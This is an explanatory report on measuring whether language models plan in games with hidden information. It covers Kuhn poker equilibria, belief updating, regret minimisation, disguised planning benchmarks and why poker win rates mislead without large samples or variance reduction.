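# Can language models plan when information is hidden? Measuring planning in games of chance and concealment

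## What does it mean to plan when part of the situation is hidden?

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now sell such models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Many of those tasks depend on facts hidden from the model, such as the lowest price a seller would accept or which of several faults made a machine fail. Researchers who want to know whether a language model can plan under these conditions have mostly used games, especially card games. Their concepts come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from older AI research on robots whose exact location is uncertain.

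Planning means choosing an action for its effect on later situations, later choices and what the player will know, whereas pattern-matching means choosing an action because the situation resembles familiar ones, without working out the consequences. The difference is hard to test because both can produce the same move, and a pattern-matcher that has seen many examples may play fairly well.

A player can be unsure about chance events that have not happened yet (the next roll of the dice in backgammon), about facts that are settled but out of sight (the card in an opponent's hand), and about what the other players will choose to do. Chess has only the last kind of uncertainty, while poker has all three. A poker player has to assign probabilities to both an opponent's hidden card and a card not yet dealt, but the opponent knows the hidden card and acts on it. An opponent's bet is therefore evidence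 about that opponent's hand. It is evidence about the rest of the deck only indirectly, because a card in the opponent's hand cannot also be in the deck. In these tests, hidden information means any fact that affects the outcome and that the player cannot see.

### A poker game with three cards

Real poker was far too big to analyse completely in 1950, so Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduced it to a game small enough to compute every optimal strategy for both players. In today's notation, the deck is a jack, a queen and a king (J, Q, K, with K highest). Each of the two players puts one chip, the ante, into the pot and draws one card; the remaining card stays face down. Player 1 either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 may also check or bet one chip. A player facing a bet either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the chip.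 If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

There are six possible deals, and after each deal the betting can run in five ways, so the whole game has thirty possible plays. A game tree lays them out. Each branching point is a situation in which chance or a player picks what happens next, and each end point has a payoff. Chess can be laid out in the same way. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues explain in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that hidden information adds a constraint to the tree. Some situations look identical to the player who has to move, and that player must treat them identically. A group of such situations is called an information set. In Kuhn poker the tree has 24 points at which a player decides, and they fall into 12 information sets of two. For example, when player 1 holds the Q and faces a bet, the information set contains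 the situation where player 2 has the J and the one where player 2 has the K.

A strategy gives a probability for each legal action at every information set. "Call against the J and fold against the K" would be an excellent way to play the Q, but it isn't a strategy because player 1 can't tell those two situations apart.

### From a bet to a belief

Suppose player 1 holds the Q and checks, and player 2 bets. The pot now holds three chips, and player 1 must pay one to call. A call wins if player 2 holds the J and loses if player 2 holds the K, so whether to call depends on how likely each card is.

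Before the bet the two cards were equally likely. The bet changes that, by an amount that depends on how player 2 plays. Kuhn's solution has player 2 betting every K in this spot and one J in three, the J being a bluff, since it can never win a showdown. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, weighs each card by how often it would have led to the bet:

$$P(J \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac14$$

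This probability distribution over what is hidden, 1/4 for the J and 3/4 for the K, is player 1's belief. Player 1 can use it to calculate the expected value of each action. Calling gains three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip otherwise, for an expected value of 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. Folding also gives 0, because the ante is already in the pot, so calling and folding are equally good against this particular opponent.

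The value of a call depends on how the opponent plays. If player 2 bluffs with a fraction *b* of the Js, the expected value of a call is (3*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*). When *b* is one half, the J has probability 1/3 and a call is worth a third of a chip. The K is still twice as likely as the J, so a player who treats the most probable card as certain will fold, losing a third of a chip on average each time. That loss is the player's regret, the expected payoff given up by taking this action instead of the best one available. Good play therefore requires the whole probability distribution over the hidden card.

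In the same example, judging a player's decisions by the chips won or lost over a few hands would often give the wrong answer. Against the opponent who bluffs with half the Js, calling is correct but loses two hands in three. Against the one who bluffs with only one J in five, calling is a mistake that loses a third of a chip on average, but it still wins one hand in six.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) test language models on an enlarged Kuhn poker with three players and twenty cards. They use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense of a distribution over hidden game variables that suffices for choosing well, and add that this need not match what philosophers of mind mean by the term. When an evaluator asks a model how likely each hidden card is, the answer is the model's stated belief, which its moves may or may not depend on.

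### Why bluffs have to be random

Player 2 bluffs with the J one time in three because that is the only rate at which player 1 can't gain by calling more or less often with the Q. If player 2 never bluffs, a bet always means the K, so player 1 folds every Q and the K earns nothing beyond the ante. If player 2 bluffs with every J, calling with the Q is worth a full chip more than folding, so player 1 always calls. Each of these replies is a best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent.

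An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. In Kuhn poker, player 2 has exactly one equilibrium strategy, which is to bluff with a third of the Js after a check, call a bet with a third of the Qs, and always bet or call with the K. Player 1 has infinitely many. Player 1 can open with a bet on the K with any probability, provided they bet the J a third as often and call with the Q with a probability of one third plus the probability of betting the J. In the simplest of these strategies, player 1 never opens the betting and calls with a third of the Qs. With all of them, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game and which Kuhn plausibly attributed to having to act first.

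The mixing has to be unpredictable. If player 2 bluffed with exactly every third J, the frequency would be right, but an attentive opponent would learn the pattern and call those bluffs. More generally, Brown and Sandholm (2017) note that an action's value depends on how often the player takes it, and that bluffing all the time would be a bad strategy even though any competitive strategy must include some bluffs.

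There is a trap in this for anyone who evaluates single decisions. Against an equilibrium player 2, calling and folding with the Q have the same expected value, so both have zero regret. It doesn't follow that a player can safely do either one every time. Suppose player 1 checks every card at first and then, facing a bet, folds the J and calls with the K. That leaves only the Q to settle, and Kuhn's payoff table gives these averages in chips per hand:

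| Player 1's habit with a Q facing a bet | Against an equilibrium opponent | Against an ideal opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | −1/18 | −1/6 | 1/9 |
| Always calls | −1/18 | −1/6 | 1/9 |
| Calls at random, one time in three | −1/18 | −1/18 | 0 |

The ideal opponent knows player 1's strategy and plays a best response to it. If player 1 always folds, the opponent bluffs with every J. If player 1 always calls, the opponent never bluffs and collects the full payoff with every K. Exploitability is how much more such an opponent could win than the value of the game allows. A strategy can therefore be highly exploitable even when each decision looks faultless on its own.

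Ordinary lookahead of the kind chess programs use can fail when information is hidden. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. A program that looks one move ahead, and assumes the other player will choose each move equally often, finds that Rock, Paper and Scissors are all worth zero. It therefore has no reason not to play Rock every time, and an opponent who notices can beat it by playing Paper. A chess position has a value that a program can try to estimate, but with hidden information a position's value depends on both players' beliefs, which depend in turn on the strategies that led there.

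### Looking ahead, and looking for information

Player 1's last decision with the Q requires a belief and a small calculation, but no lookahead, because nothing follows it. The planning is in the earlier choice to check. If player 1 bets the Q immediately, player 2 folds the J and calls with the K, so player 1 wins one chip or loses two, counting the ante, for an average of −1/2. Checking first averages −1/3 against an equilibrium opponent. Checking is better because of how it affects player 2's next move. As Kuhn explains, player 1 loses as much to the K by betting first as by checking and calling, but player 2 will sometimes bluff with the J after a check and never after a bet. Checking also gives player 1 evidence before a second chip is at risk, since the probability that player 2 holds the J drops from 1/2 to 1/4 if player 2 bets.

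Player 1 can check the K, the best card in the deck, without losing anything against an equilibrium opponent, because the opponent's bluffs after a check make up for the calls that a bet would have won. Kuhn called this underbidding. A player who has learned only the rule "bet strong hands, check weak ones" would not find this play.

The single-player version of all this is older in AI than any work on language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from a robot in an office building whose moves sometimes fail or overshoot and whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. They model its problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*,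 a reward for each action in each state, and a probability *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) of observing *o* on arriving in *s′*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot never sees the state. It keeps a belief *b* and revises it after each step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the robot to each place, multiplying by *O* gives more weight to places that better fit the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

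Their small example is a corridor of four squares with the goal in the third. The other three look the same, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west; at the ends of the corridor it stays put if the way is blocked. If it then fails to see the goal, its belief goes from a third each to 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east and another failure, the fourth square has 0.74. Not seeing something was informative both times. The belief also contains everything in the robot's history that bears on its next choice, so a robot that keeps it up to date can throw the history away. (A language model playing a game typically gets the history as text and has to work out the belief itself, or do without.)

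Two features of this framework apply to the rest of this report. First, a plan is a mapping from situations to actions that covers whatever may happen, rather than a fixed list of steps, as in everyday speech. Second, there is no separate class of actions for gathering information. Reading a sign on the wall takes time and brings the robot no closer to the goal, but it can be the best move if the robot is unsure enough of where it is. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that in general every action both changes the world and yields information, and that an optimal player weighs the two together.

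If player 2's strategy were fixed, Kuhn poker would be a POMDP for player 1, with player 2's card as the hidden state and the bet as an observation. In a real game the strategy isn't fixed, and what a bet reveals depends on what player 2 thinks player 1 holds, which depends on what player 1's own actions have revealed. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) says this recursion makes it hard to reason about a single situation in isolation.

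### Computing the right answer

Games are useful to an evaluator because their rules are exact and, in small games, the correct answer can be computed exactly. In Kuhn poker, anyone can work out what a player should have believed about the opponent's card, whereas no one can say for certain what a negotiator should have believed about the other side. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, test language models on games because the uncertainty is real but every decision can still be compared with a computable reference. A win rate cannot separate a sound decision from a lucky one. They take Kuhn poker as the base case and add four other small games. At each decision they compute the equilibrium posterior, such as the 1/4 for the J, which is the belief that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy.

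The equilibrium posterior is the correct belief only if the opponent plays that equilibrium, so it is wrong against a habitual bluffer. It can also depend on which equilibrium the evaluator picked. Suppose player 2 holds the J and sees player 1 check. In the equilibrium where player 1 never opens the betting, player 1 has the K half the time. In the one where player 1 always bets the K, a check rules out the K. Both equilibria are valid solutions of the game, so a model could defend either belief.

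Kuhn could solve his game by hand. For anything much larger, the usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. A program plays the game against itself repeatedly, beginning with random moves. At each information set, it keeps a running total for every action of how much more it would have earned by always taking that action there, weighted by how likely chance and the opponent were to bring the game to that point. The weighting leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. On the next round, the program picks actions in proportion to their positive totals. In Kuhn poker, a player 1 with the Q who faces a random bettor finds that calling is worth a chip more than folding, so the total for calling grows. When player 1 calls often, bluffing with the J loses more, so bluffs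 become rarer and calling then earns less. The strategy may keep swinging from round to round, but its average over all rounds settles down. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. They also proved that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, low regret for both players makes the average strategies a near-equilibrium.

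A later variant, CFR+, resets any negative total to zero after each round, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, so that an action with a bad start can recover quickly. With it Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, essentially solved the two-player form of Texas hold'em in which all bets have a fixed size. That game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, against Kuhn's twelve, and an ideal opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from the resulting strategy. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.)

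### Programs that already do this

No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, is larger still. The two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and nobody can compute its equilibrium exactly, but specialised programs have beaten professionals at it. Poker players measure results in big blinds won per hundred hands (bb/100), and professionals consider 5 bb/100 a sizeable margin. In late 2016, DeepStack, the program of Moravčík and colleagues, won by about 49 bb/100 over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Most of the professionals did not finish the 3,000 hands asked of them, and Brown and Sandholm object that they were not specialists in the two-player game. In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's own program, Libratus, beat four specialists by 14.7 bb/100 over 120,000 hands.

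Six-player poker is harder in theory than two-player poker. When two players have opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if they take turns in each seat. With more players, that guarantee no longer holds, and CFR may not reach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus (2019) still won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, over 10,000 hands at tables with five elite professionals. Computing its basic strategy would have cost about $144 in rented computer time.

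These poker programs plan by any reasonable definition, and their planning is explicit in the code. Before acting, Pluribus works out how it would play every hand it could be holding at that point, so that its bets don't reveal its actual hand. DeepStack looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network, trained on millions of solved poker situations, to estimate what each possible hand is worth given both players' ranges of hands.

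So before 2020, machines could already plan under hidden information better than the best humans, but people had designed that ability into them. The methods apply beyond poker, as Brown and Sandholm point out, but somebody has to encode each new game and run the computation again. A general-purpose language model gets the rules in a paragraph of English, perhaps for a game an evaluator has just generated, and has no equilibrium solver unless someone supplies one as a tool. Its training data also contains a great deal about poker, quite possibly including Kuhn's solution.

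## How can a test tell planning from remembered patterns?

Suppose a language model playing poker holds a medium-strength hand, faces a bet, and calls about as often as it should. It may have worked out what the opponent is likely to hold, or it may have seen the answer in training, since poker books, forum advice and the output of equilibrium solvers are widely available online. Contamination is the presence of test material, or close variants of it, in a model's training data. The companies behind the leading models don't publish that data, so an outside evaluator can rarely prove that a position is absent from it.

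Bad play is also ambiguous evidence of whether a model planned. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports both "heuristic bias" and "knowing-doing gaps" when language models play poker. A model that relies on rules of thumb hasn't planned, but one that reasons its way to the right move and then plays another may have planned and failed to act on the plan.

An evaluator needs situations in which a planner and a pattern-matcher would act differently. Researchers have tried five ways of finding such situations, but each leaves some questions unanswered.

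### New rules

The simplest approach is to use games whose strategy nobody has written about. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GameBench*, picked nine board, card and deception games with no published strategy guides and no forums devoted to playing them better. GPT-4 rated below a player that moved at random, mostly because it lost every match of Sea Battle. When prompted to reason step by step, it rated above the random player but still below the human one. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzlePlex*, used 15 puzzles with no publicly available strategies and wrote their own programs to compare the models with. They left the puzzles involving chance, which are the ones most like a card game, out of turn-by-turn play because the results vary so much that enough runs would have cost too much.

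A game's obscurity is hard to verify and doesn't last. Costarelli and colleagues found that GPT-4 already knew the rules of their games, but they couldn't tell whether it had also read advice on playing them. For future work, they proposed giving the model a strategy guide and measuring how much it improves, since the guide should help more in a game whose strategy is new to the model. They did nothing to keep the games out of later training data.

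Other suites from the same period used well-known games. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used ten, including tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. In the four games with no chance and nothing hidden, the language models won almost no matches against a program that simulates many continuations before each move. In most of the games with chance or hidden information, they were about level with it, and GPT-4 beat it at Kuhn poker. These closer results are weak evidence of skill under uncertainty, because each pairing played only 50 matches and luck narrows the gap between good and bad players. Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that games this small may not separate models of similar skill. In *AvalonBench* (2023), which uses a game of hidden roles, ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games on the good side, while a simple rule-based program playing in its place won 38.2%.

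Suites like these become less useful as the best models all reach similarly high scores and as the games, and discussion of them, enter the training data of later models. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GenStrat*, respond by using a program to generate new card games on demand. They note that a model cannot have memorised the solution to a new game, but it can still apply general strategic knowledge.

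### The same game in other words

Another approach keeps the game and changes its description. If a model works from the rules and payoffs, new names shouldn't change its play.

The best-known example uses Blocksworld, an old planning exercise in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves" but the logic stays the same. An early version of the test appears in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), where none of three models found the shortest plan for more than 1.3% of the problems with misleading names. GPT-4 later solved 4.3% of the problems with misleading words and 2% with random ones, and *PlanBench* concluded that GPT-4's successes on the plain version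 were more likely pattern-matching than reasoning. The clearest evidence for that reading comes from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), where a model trained specifically on planning problems scored zero on the disguised ones because it ignored the new vocabulary and kept producing the original Blocksworld actions.

Scores began to rise in 2024 with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The best earlier model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) solved 62.6% of the plain problems. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of them and 52.8% of the disguised ones, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). It also solved 37.3% of a new set that used random strings in case the familiar disguise had appeared in the training data.

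The random strings may since have leaked as well. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open model, the same puzzles under 15 sets of names. When the names were random strings, the model explicitly identified the puzzles as Blocksworld and translated the terms back. This took about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other disguises. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across the sets, compared with 96% on the plain version. It did worst when the replacement words formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting. A low score on disguised problems therefore partly reflects how distracting the disguise is.

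Reported scores for newer models vary widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld for Google's Gemini-3-flash, working without tools, and 33.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's low score probably reflects its setup more than its ability, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% over four PlanBench sets on which GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%. The grader was also a language model, and its verdicts on the same GPT-5.4 answers varied by six percentage points between gradings.

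Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp provide firmer evidence in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, some far larger than PlanBench's (up to 477 blocks instead of five), and checked every plan with a program. For comparison, they ran classical planners, specialised search programs that are unaffected by names.

| | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
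|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Recognition is a concern here too, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning named the original problem behind the disguise in four of the eight domains. But the disguise lowered the model's score by seven tasks both in those four domains and in the other four, where the drop should have been larger if recognition explained the score. The old argument that language models fail without the familiar words no longer holds for the best of them. However, all these problems are fully visible and involve no chance, so they don't measure how the same models handle an opponent's hidden card.

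Evaluators can also change the story around a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari, reading the rates off its published charts. GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was a business meeting and cooperated 98.7% of the time when it was a conversation between friends. This is weaker evidence against planning than it looks, because a story about friends gives a player some reason to care about the other's payoff.

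Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same factor leaves it strategically unchanged, so a change in how a model plays is harder to justify. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), this rescaling shifted cooperation rates by as much as 0.636, and in opposite directions for different models. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), most models chose the equilibrium move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection, when given only the payoffs without a story.

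Consistent play doesn't prove planning either. GPT-3.5's play changed least between the two stories, but it cooperated only 19% of the time in the business version of a related game where cooperating is always best. As Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out, a model can be perfectly consistent by ignoring the game, so a test also needs cases where play should change.

### Changing only what comes later

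In one simple test game, the player first chooses Stop or Go. Stop gives 2 points and ends the game. Go leads to a face-down card worth +6 or −4 points with equal chance, which the player can take for its value or decline for 0. In one version, the dealer turns the card over before the player decides whether to take it, and in the other it stays face down.

If the player will see the card, Go is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3, since they can take the +6 and decline the −4. If not, taking the card blind averages ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, which is better than declining but less than the 2 from Stop. The best first move is therefore Go in the first version and Stop in the second, although the two versions differ only in a rule about the later stage. The wrong first move loses one point on average in either version. To get both right, a player has to anticipate what they will know later.

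A single pair of questions is weak evidence. Someone guessing gets both right a quarter of the time, and so does anyone with the habit "go if you'll get to look", every time. Variants deal with both problems:

| Card | Stop pays | Go, card shown | Go, card hidden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 or −4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Go if shown, Stop if hidden |
| +6 or −4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Stop in both |
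| +6 or −4 | ½ | 3 | 1 | Go in both |
| +6 or 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Go in both |

The habit fails in one version of each of the last three rows. In the bottom row, seeing the card adds no value because there is no loss to avoid. In general, if the card is worth +*h* or −*l* with equal chance, Go is worth *h*/2 when the player sees the card and the larger of 0 and (*h* − *l*)/2 when they don't. The first move should change only if Stop is worth an amount between those two values. An evaluator can generate thousands of such games and give each one new names.

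The instructions have to state that the aim is the highest average score. Otherwise, a cautious player could reasonably prefer a certain 2 to an even chance of 6 or nothing. A player may also fail only because of an arithmetic mistake. A player may succeed by using a method learned in training, since textbooks on decision-making are full of problems like this. This is a weak objection because the player still has to work out the consequences when using that method.

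Psychologists have used the idea for years. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which people learn a two-stage task, find out that the final rewards have been swapped, and choose again from the start. Someone who remembers only how much reward each first move used to bring will repeat the old choice.

Researchers have already given language models a related test, the two-step task. Each first choice usually leads to one particular place and occasionally to another. If a player finds a reward after an occasional detour, a player acting on habit repeats the first choice, while a planner switches to the choice that usually leads to that place. GPT-3 behaved like the planner in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), which took this as a sign of deliberate reasoning about the task, and *CogBench* (2024) included the test in a standard set. But *A Unified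 Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) explains that when the routes never change, a player can learn to link a reward in a particular place directly to a first choice, which looks much like planning. That explanation is more believable for GPT-3, given how models of its generation did on Blocksworld. Stop/Go avoids the problem if the model plays each variant once, with no earlier rounds to learn from.

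Kingston and colleagues combine both kinds of check in hidden-information games. Their paired runs test whether a model plays the same way when the game is described differently and whether its play changes when the payoffs change.

### Comparing with a player who looks one step ahead

A shortsighted player in Stop/Go might value Go at 1, the card's average, and stop in both versions. Comparing a model with this kind of player is informative only when looking further ahead would change the move.

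In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on a board game in which the first player to line up four pieces wins. They used GPT-5 to turn the models' written reasoning into trees of the moves and replies each model had considered. They then tried to predict each model's actual moves with two methods. The deeper method carried values back from the deepest positions in the tree, while the shortsighted method scored only the position right after each candidate move. The shortsighted method predicted better for every model. When the two methods disagreed and one was right, the shortsighted method was right in 1,236 cases and the deeper method in 512. In earlier work on people playing the same game, the deeper method predicted moves better.

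How much this proves depends on the scoring formula. Chen and colleagues' formula counts threats, such as three in a row with room for a fourth, and a good count of threats already reflects some lookahead. In the extreme case, a player who has memorised the exact value of every position never needs to look more than one step ahead. The analysis also covers only models whose full reasoning is public, which excludes the leading commercial ones, and it uses a game with no hidden information.

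### Reading the written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is no substitute for these tests. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), a study of a Vietnamese board game, measures "planning depth" by the number of steps a model writes per move, which shows little more than how much the model writes. It reports a depth of more than 250 for one Llama model.

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what produced the choice. Kingston and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and others showing that a model's explanation can systematically misstate the real reason for its answer. The move can also fail to match the written reasoning. Duan and colleagues found that in 45% of GPT-4's mistakes, the largest group, the model made a sensible plan and then a move that didn't fit it.

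Deleting parts of a model's written reasoning is a better test of planning than reading it. Chen and colleagues removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. With all discussion of the chosen move removed, the models chose a different move in 32% to 60% of cases, so the written reasoning does affect the choice. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The deeper analysis therefore seems to have had little effect on the choice, although a paragraph about immediate consequences may already contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead.

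Reasoning text is useful for detecting when a model recognises a problem, as with the disguised Blocksworld problems. But a model can recognise a problem without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't.

### What should count as planning?

Researchers disagree about whether good results are enough to show that a model plans. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the question "can LLMs plan?" is becoming settled, because LLMs have produced valid plans, some of them hundreds of steps long, for hard new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that success doesn't show what procedure produced it, and that a shortsighted procedure can still score well.

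Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, show that two models can do the same task in different ways. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the word "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the line. When researchers suppressed that word, the line ended in "habit" instead. Google's small Gemma-2-2B also produced a rhyme, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign of the rhyming word until the last moment. They count only Claude's method as planning, because they require an internal trace of the later word to appear early and shape the words in between.

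Their test would be hard to use on poker because it is inconclusive when the target word is already in the prompt, and a list of legal moves includes "call" and "fold". Choosing a rhyme in advance is also very different from weighing uncertain outcomes. Internal evidence can still help explain a result. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's internal representations of an action became more similar across different disguises as it reasoned, and that inserting the later representations early on improved its accuracy. Sobotka and colleagues have looked inside models for beliefs about hidden cards.

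For most purposes, though, the right behavioural test can show more than Chen and colleagues allow. An evaluator can check whether a model chooses its moves for their later effects by changing those effects and seeing whether the moves change accordingly. A model that gets the first move right across thousands of Stop/Go variants is planning in those games, whatever the mechanism. Examining its internals would mainly help predict where its planning will fail.

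Researchers also disagree about whether applying general rules of thumb should be enough to pass. Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure how well strategic knowledge carries over to new games, so they count a model that applies it successfully as passing. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) are stricter in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They regard adapting familiar heuristics as partly memory, and scatter chess pieces at random to create positions where such heuristics are little use. Play got worse as positions became less familiar, and illegal moves rose sharply even though the rules hadn't changed. Most of the models used little or no extended reasoning, so these results are weaker evidence of what the strongest models can do at full reasoning effort.

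Doing well at a new game doesn't necessarily require planning. Someone who has learned from poker to bet strong hands may do well in an unfamiliar card game without thinking ahead. To distinguish planning from remembered advice, a test needs hands where the usual advice is wrong.

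## Why can a model's winnings or win rate mislead?

The obvious way to score a card game is by money won. In late October 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em against each other for play money at PokerBattle.ai, an online event. OpenAI's o3 came first with a profit of $36,691 after 3,799 hands. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reproduces the organiser's final results table with these figures, and tbreak's *AI Bots Played Poker for 5 Days. Here’s Who Won* gives the same profit and a big blind of $20. That works out at 1,835 big blinds, or 48 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, by Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), puts a strong professional's win rate at about 5 bb/100.

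Luck and weak opponents are more likely explanations for o3's result than o3 being ten times as good as a professional. An evaluator can estimate how much luck and weak opponents could each have contributed.

### How many hands are enough?

Suppose a player's result on a single hand has a standard deviation of σ big blinds. After *n* independent hands, the average result has a standard error of σ/√*n*. By the usual 95% convention, an average counts as different from zero if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. A test in which the true edge is exactly 1.96 standard errors would still miss it half the time, so evaluators usually ask for an 80% chance of detection. For that, the true edge δ has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

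$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) measured a σ of about 13 big blinds per hand from a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em that a poker program played against itself. An edge of 5 bb/100 is 0.05 big blinds per hand, so detecting it takes (2.8 × 13 / 0.05)² hands, or about 530,000. The last column below uses the smaller σ of about 4 that they got with AIVAT, their method for removing luck from the results.

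| True edge (bb/100) | Hands needed, counting chips | Hands needed, with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530,000 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 132,000 | 13,000 |
| 20 | 33,000 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 5,300 | 510 |

Comparing two models that each play the same third opponent takes twice as many hands for each of them, because both averages are uncertain.

In 2015, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by just over 9 bb/100 in 80,000 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. With σ at 13, the formula gives a standard error of 4.6 bb/100, so the loss was about two standard errors. This is consistent with Burch and colleagues' description of the loss as only on the edge of significance.

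Language models can play more hands than people can, but each hand costs money. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a large arena of games between language models for Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle. Their average 100-hand poker match cost about $35. At that price, it would cost around $185,000 to detect an edge as large as a professional's between two models by counting the chips they win.

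For o3's 3,799 hands, the same σ gives a standard error of 21 bb/100. This is rough because σ may differ at a table with more players, and the hands weren't fully independent (stacks carried over and the models kept notes on each other). o3's 48 bb/100 is 2.3 standard errors above zero, which would look significant if o3 were the only model considered, but it was singled out for coming first out of nine. If all nine models had been equally good, the luckiest would have won a little over 30 bb/100 on average, and would have reached 48 about one time in ten. o3 finished $3,050, or about 150 big blinds, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in second place, a gap that one large pot could cover. According to tbreak, o3 won three of the five largest pots.

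The clearest result was for the last-place model, Meta's Llama 4, which lost its whole bankroll of $100,000, or 5,000 big blinds, in at most 3,799 hands. That is a loss of at least 132 big blinds per 100 hands, more than six standard errors below zero. A player who folded every hand at a nine-seat table would have lost only the blinds, about 17 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Dealing the same cards twice

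Much of the luck in poker comes from the cards, so an evaluator can play every deal twice, with the players swapping cards the second time. Suppose a model wins 100 big blinds with aces against kings, then plays the kings against the aces. If it loses 100, it nets zero across the two games. If it loses only 40, it nets 60, and that difference comes from how the two players handled the same cards.

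Poker researchers duplicated the hands in an early match between a program called Polaris and two professionals. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* lists Phil Laak as $2,670 ahead and Ali Eslami as $2,275 behind. Either result alone would suggest a clear winner, but together they put the humans $395 ahead over 3,990 duplicated hands, which was not a significant difference. The method also works with more than two players. Softmax, an AI company, deals the same deck twice and moves everyone half-way round the table for the second deal.

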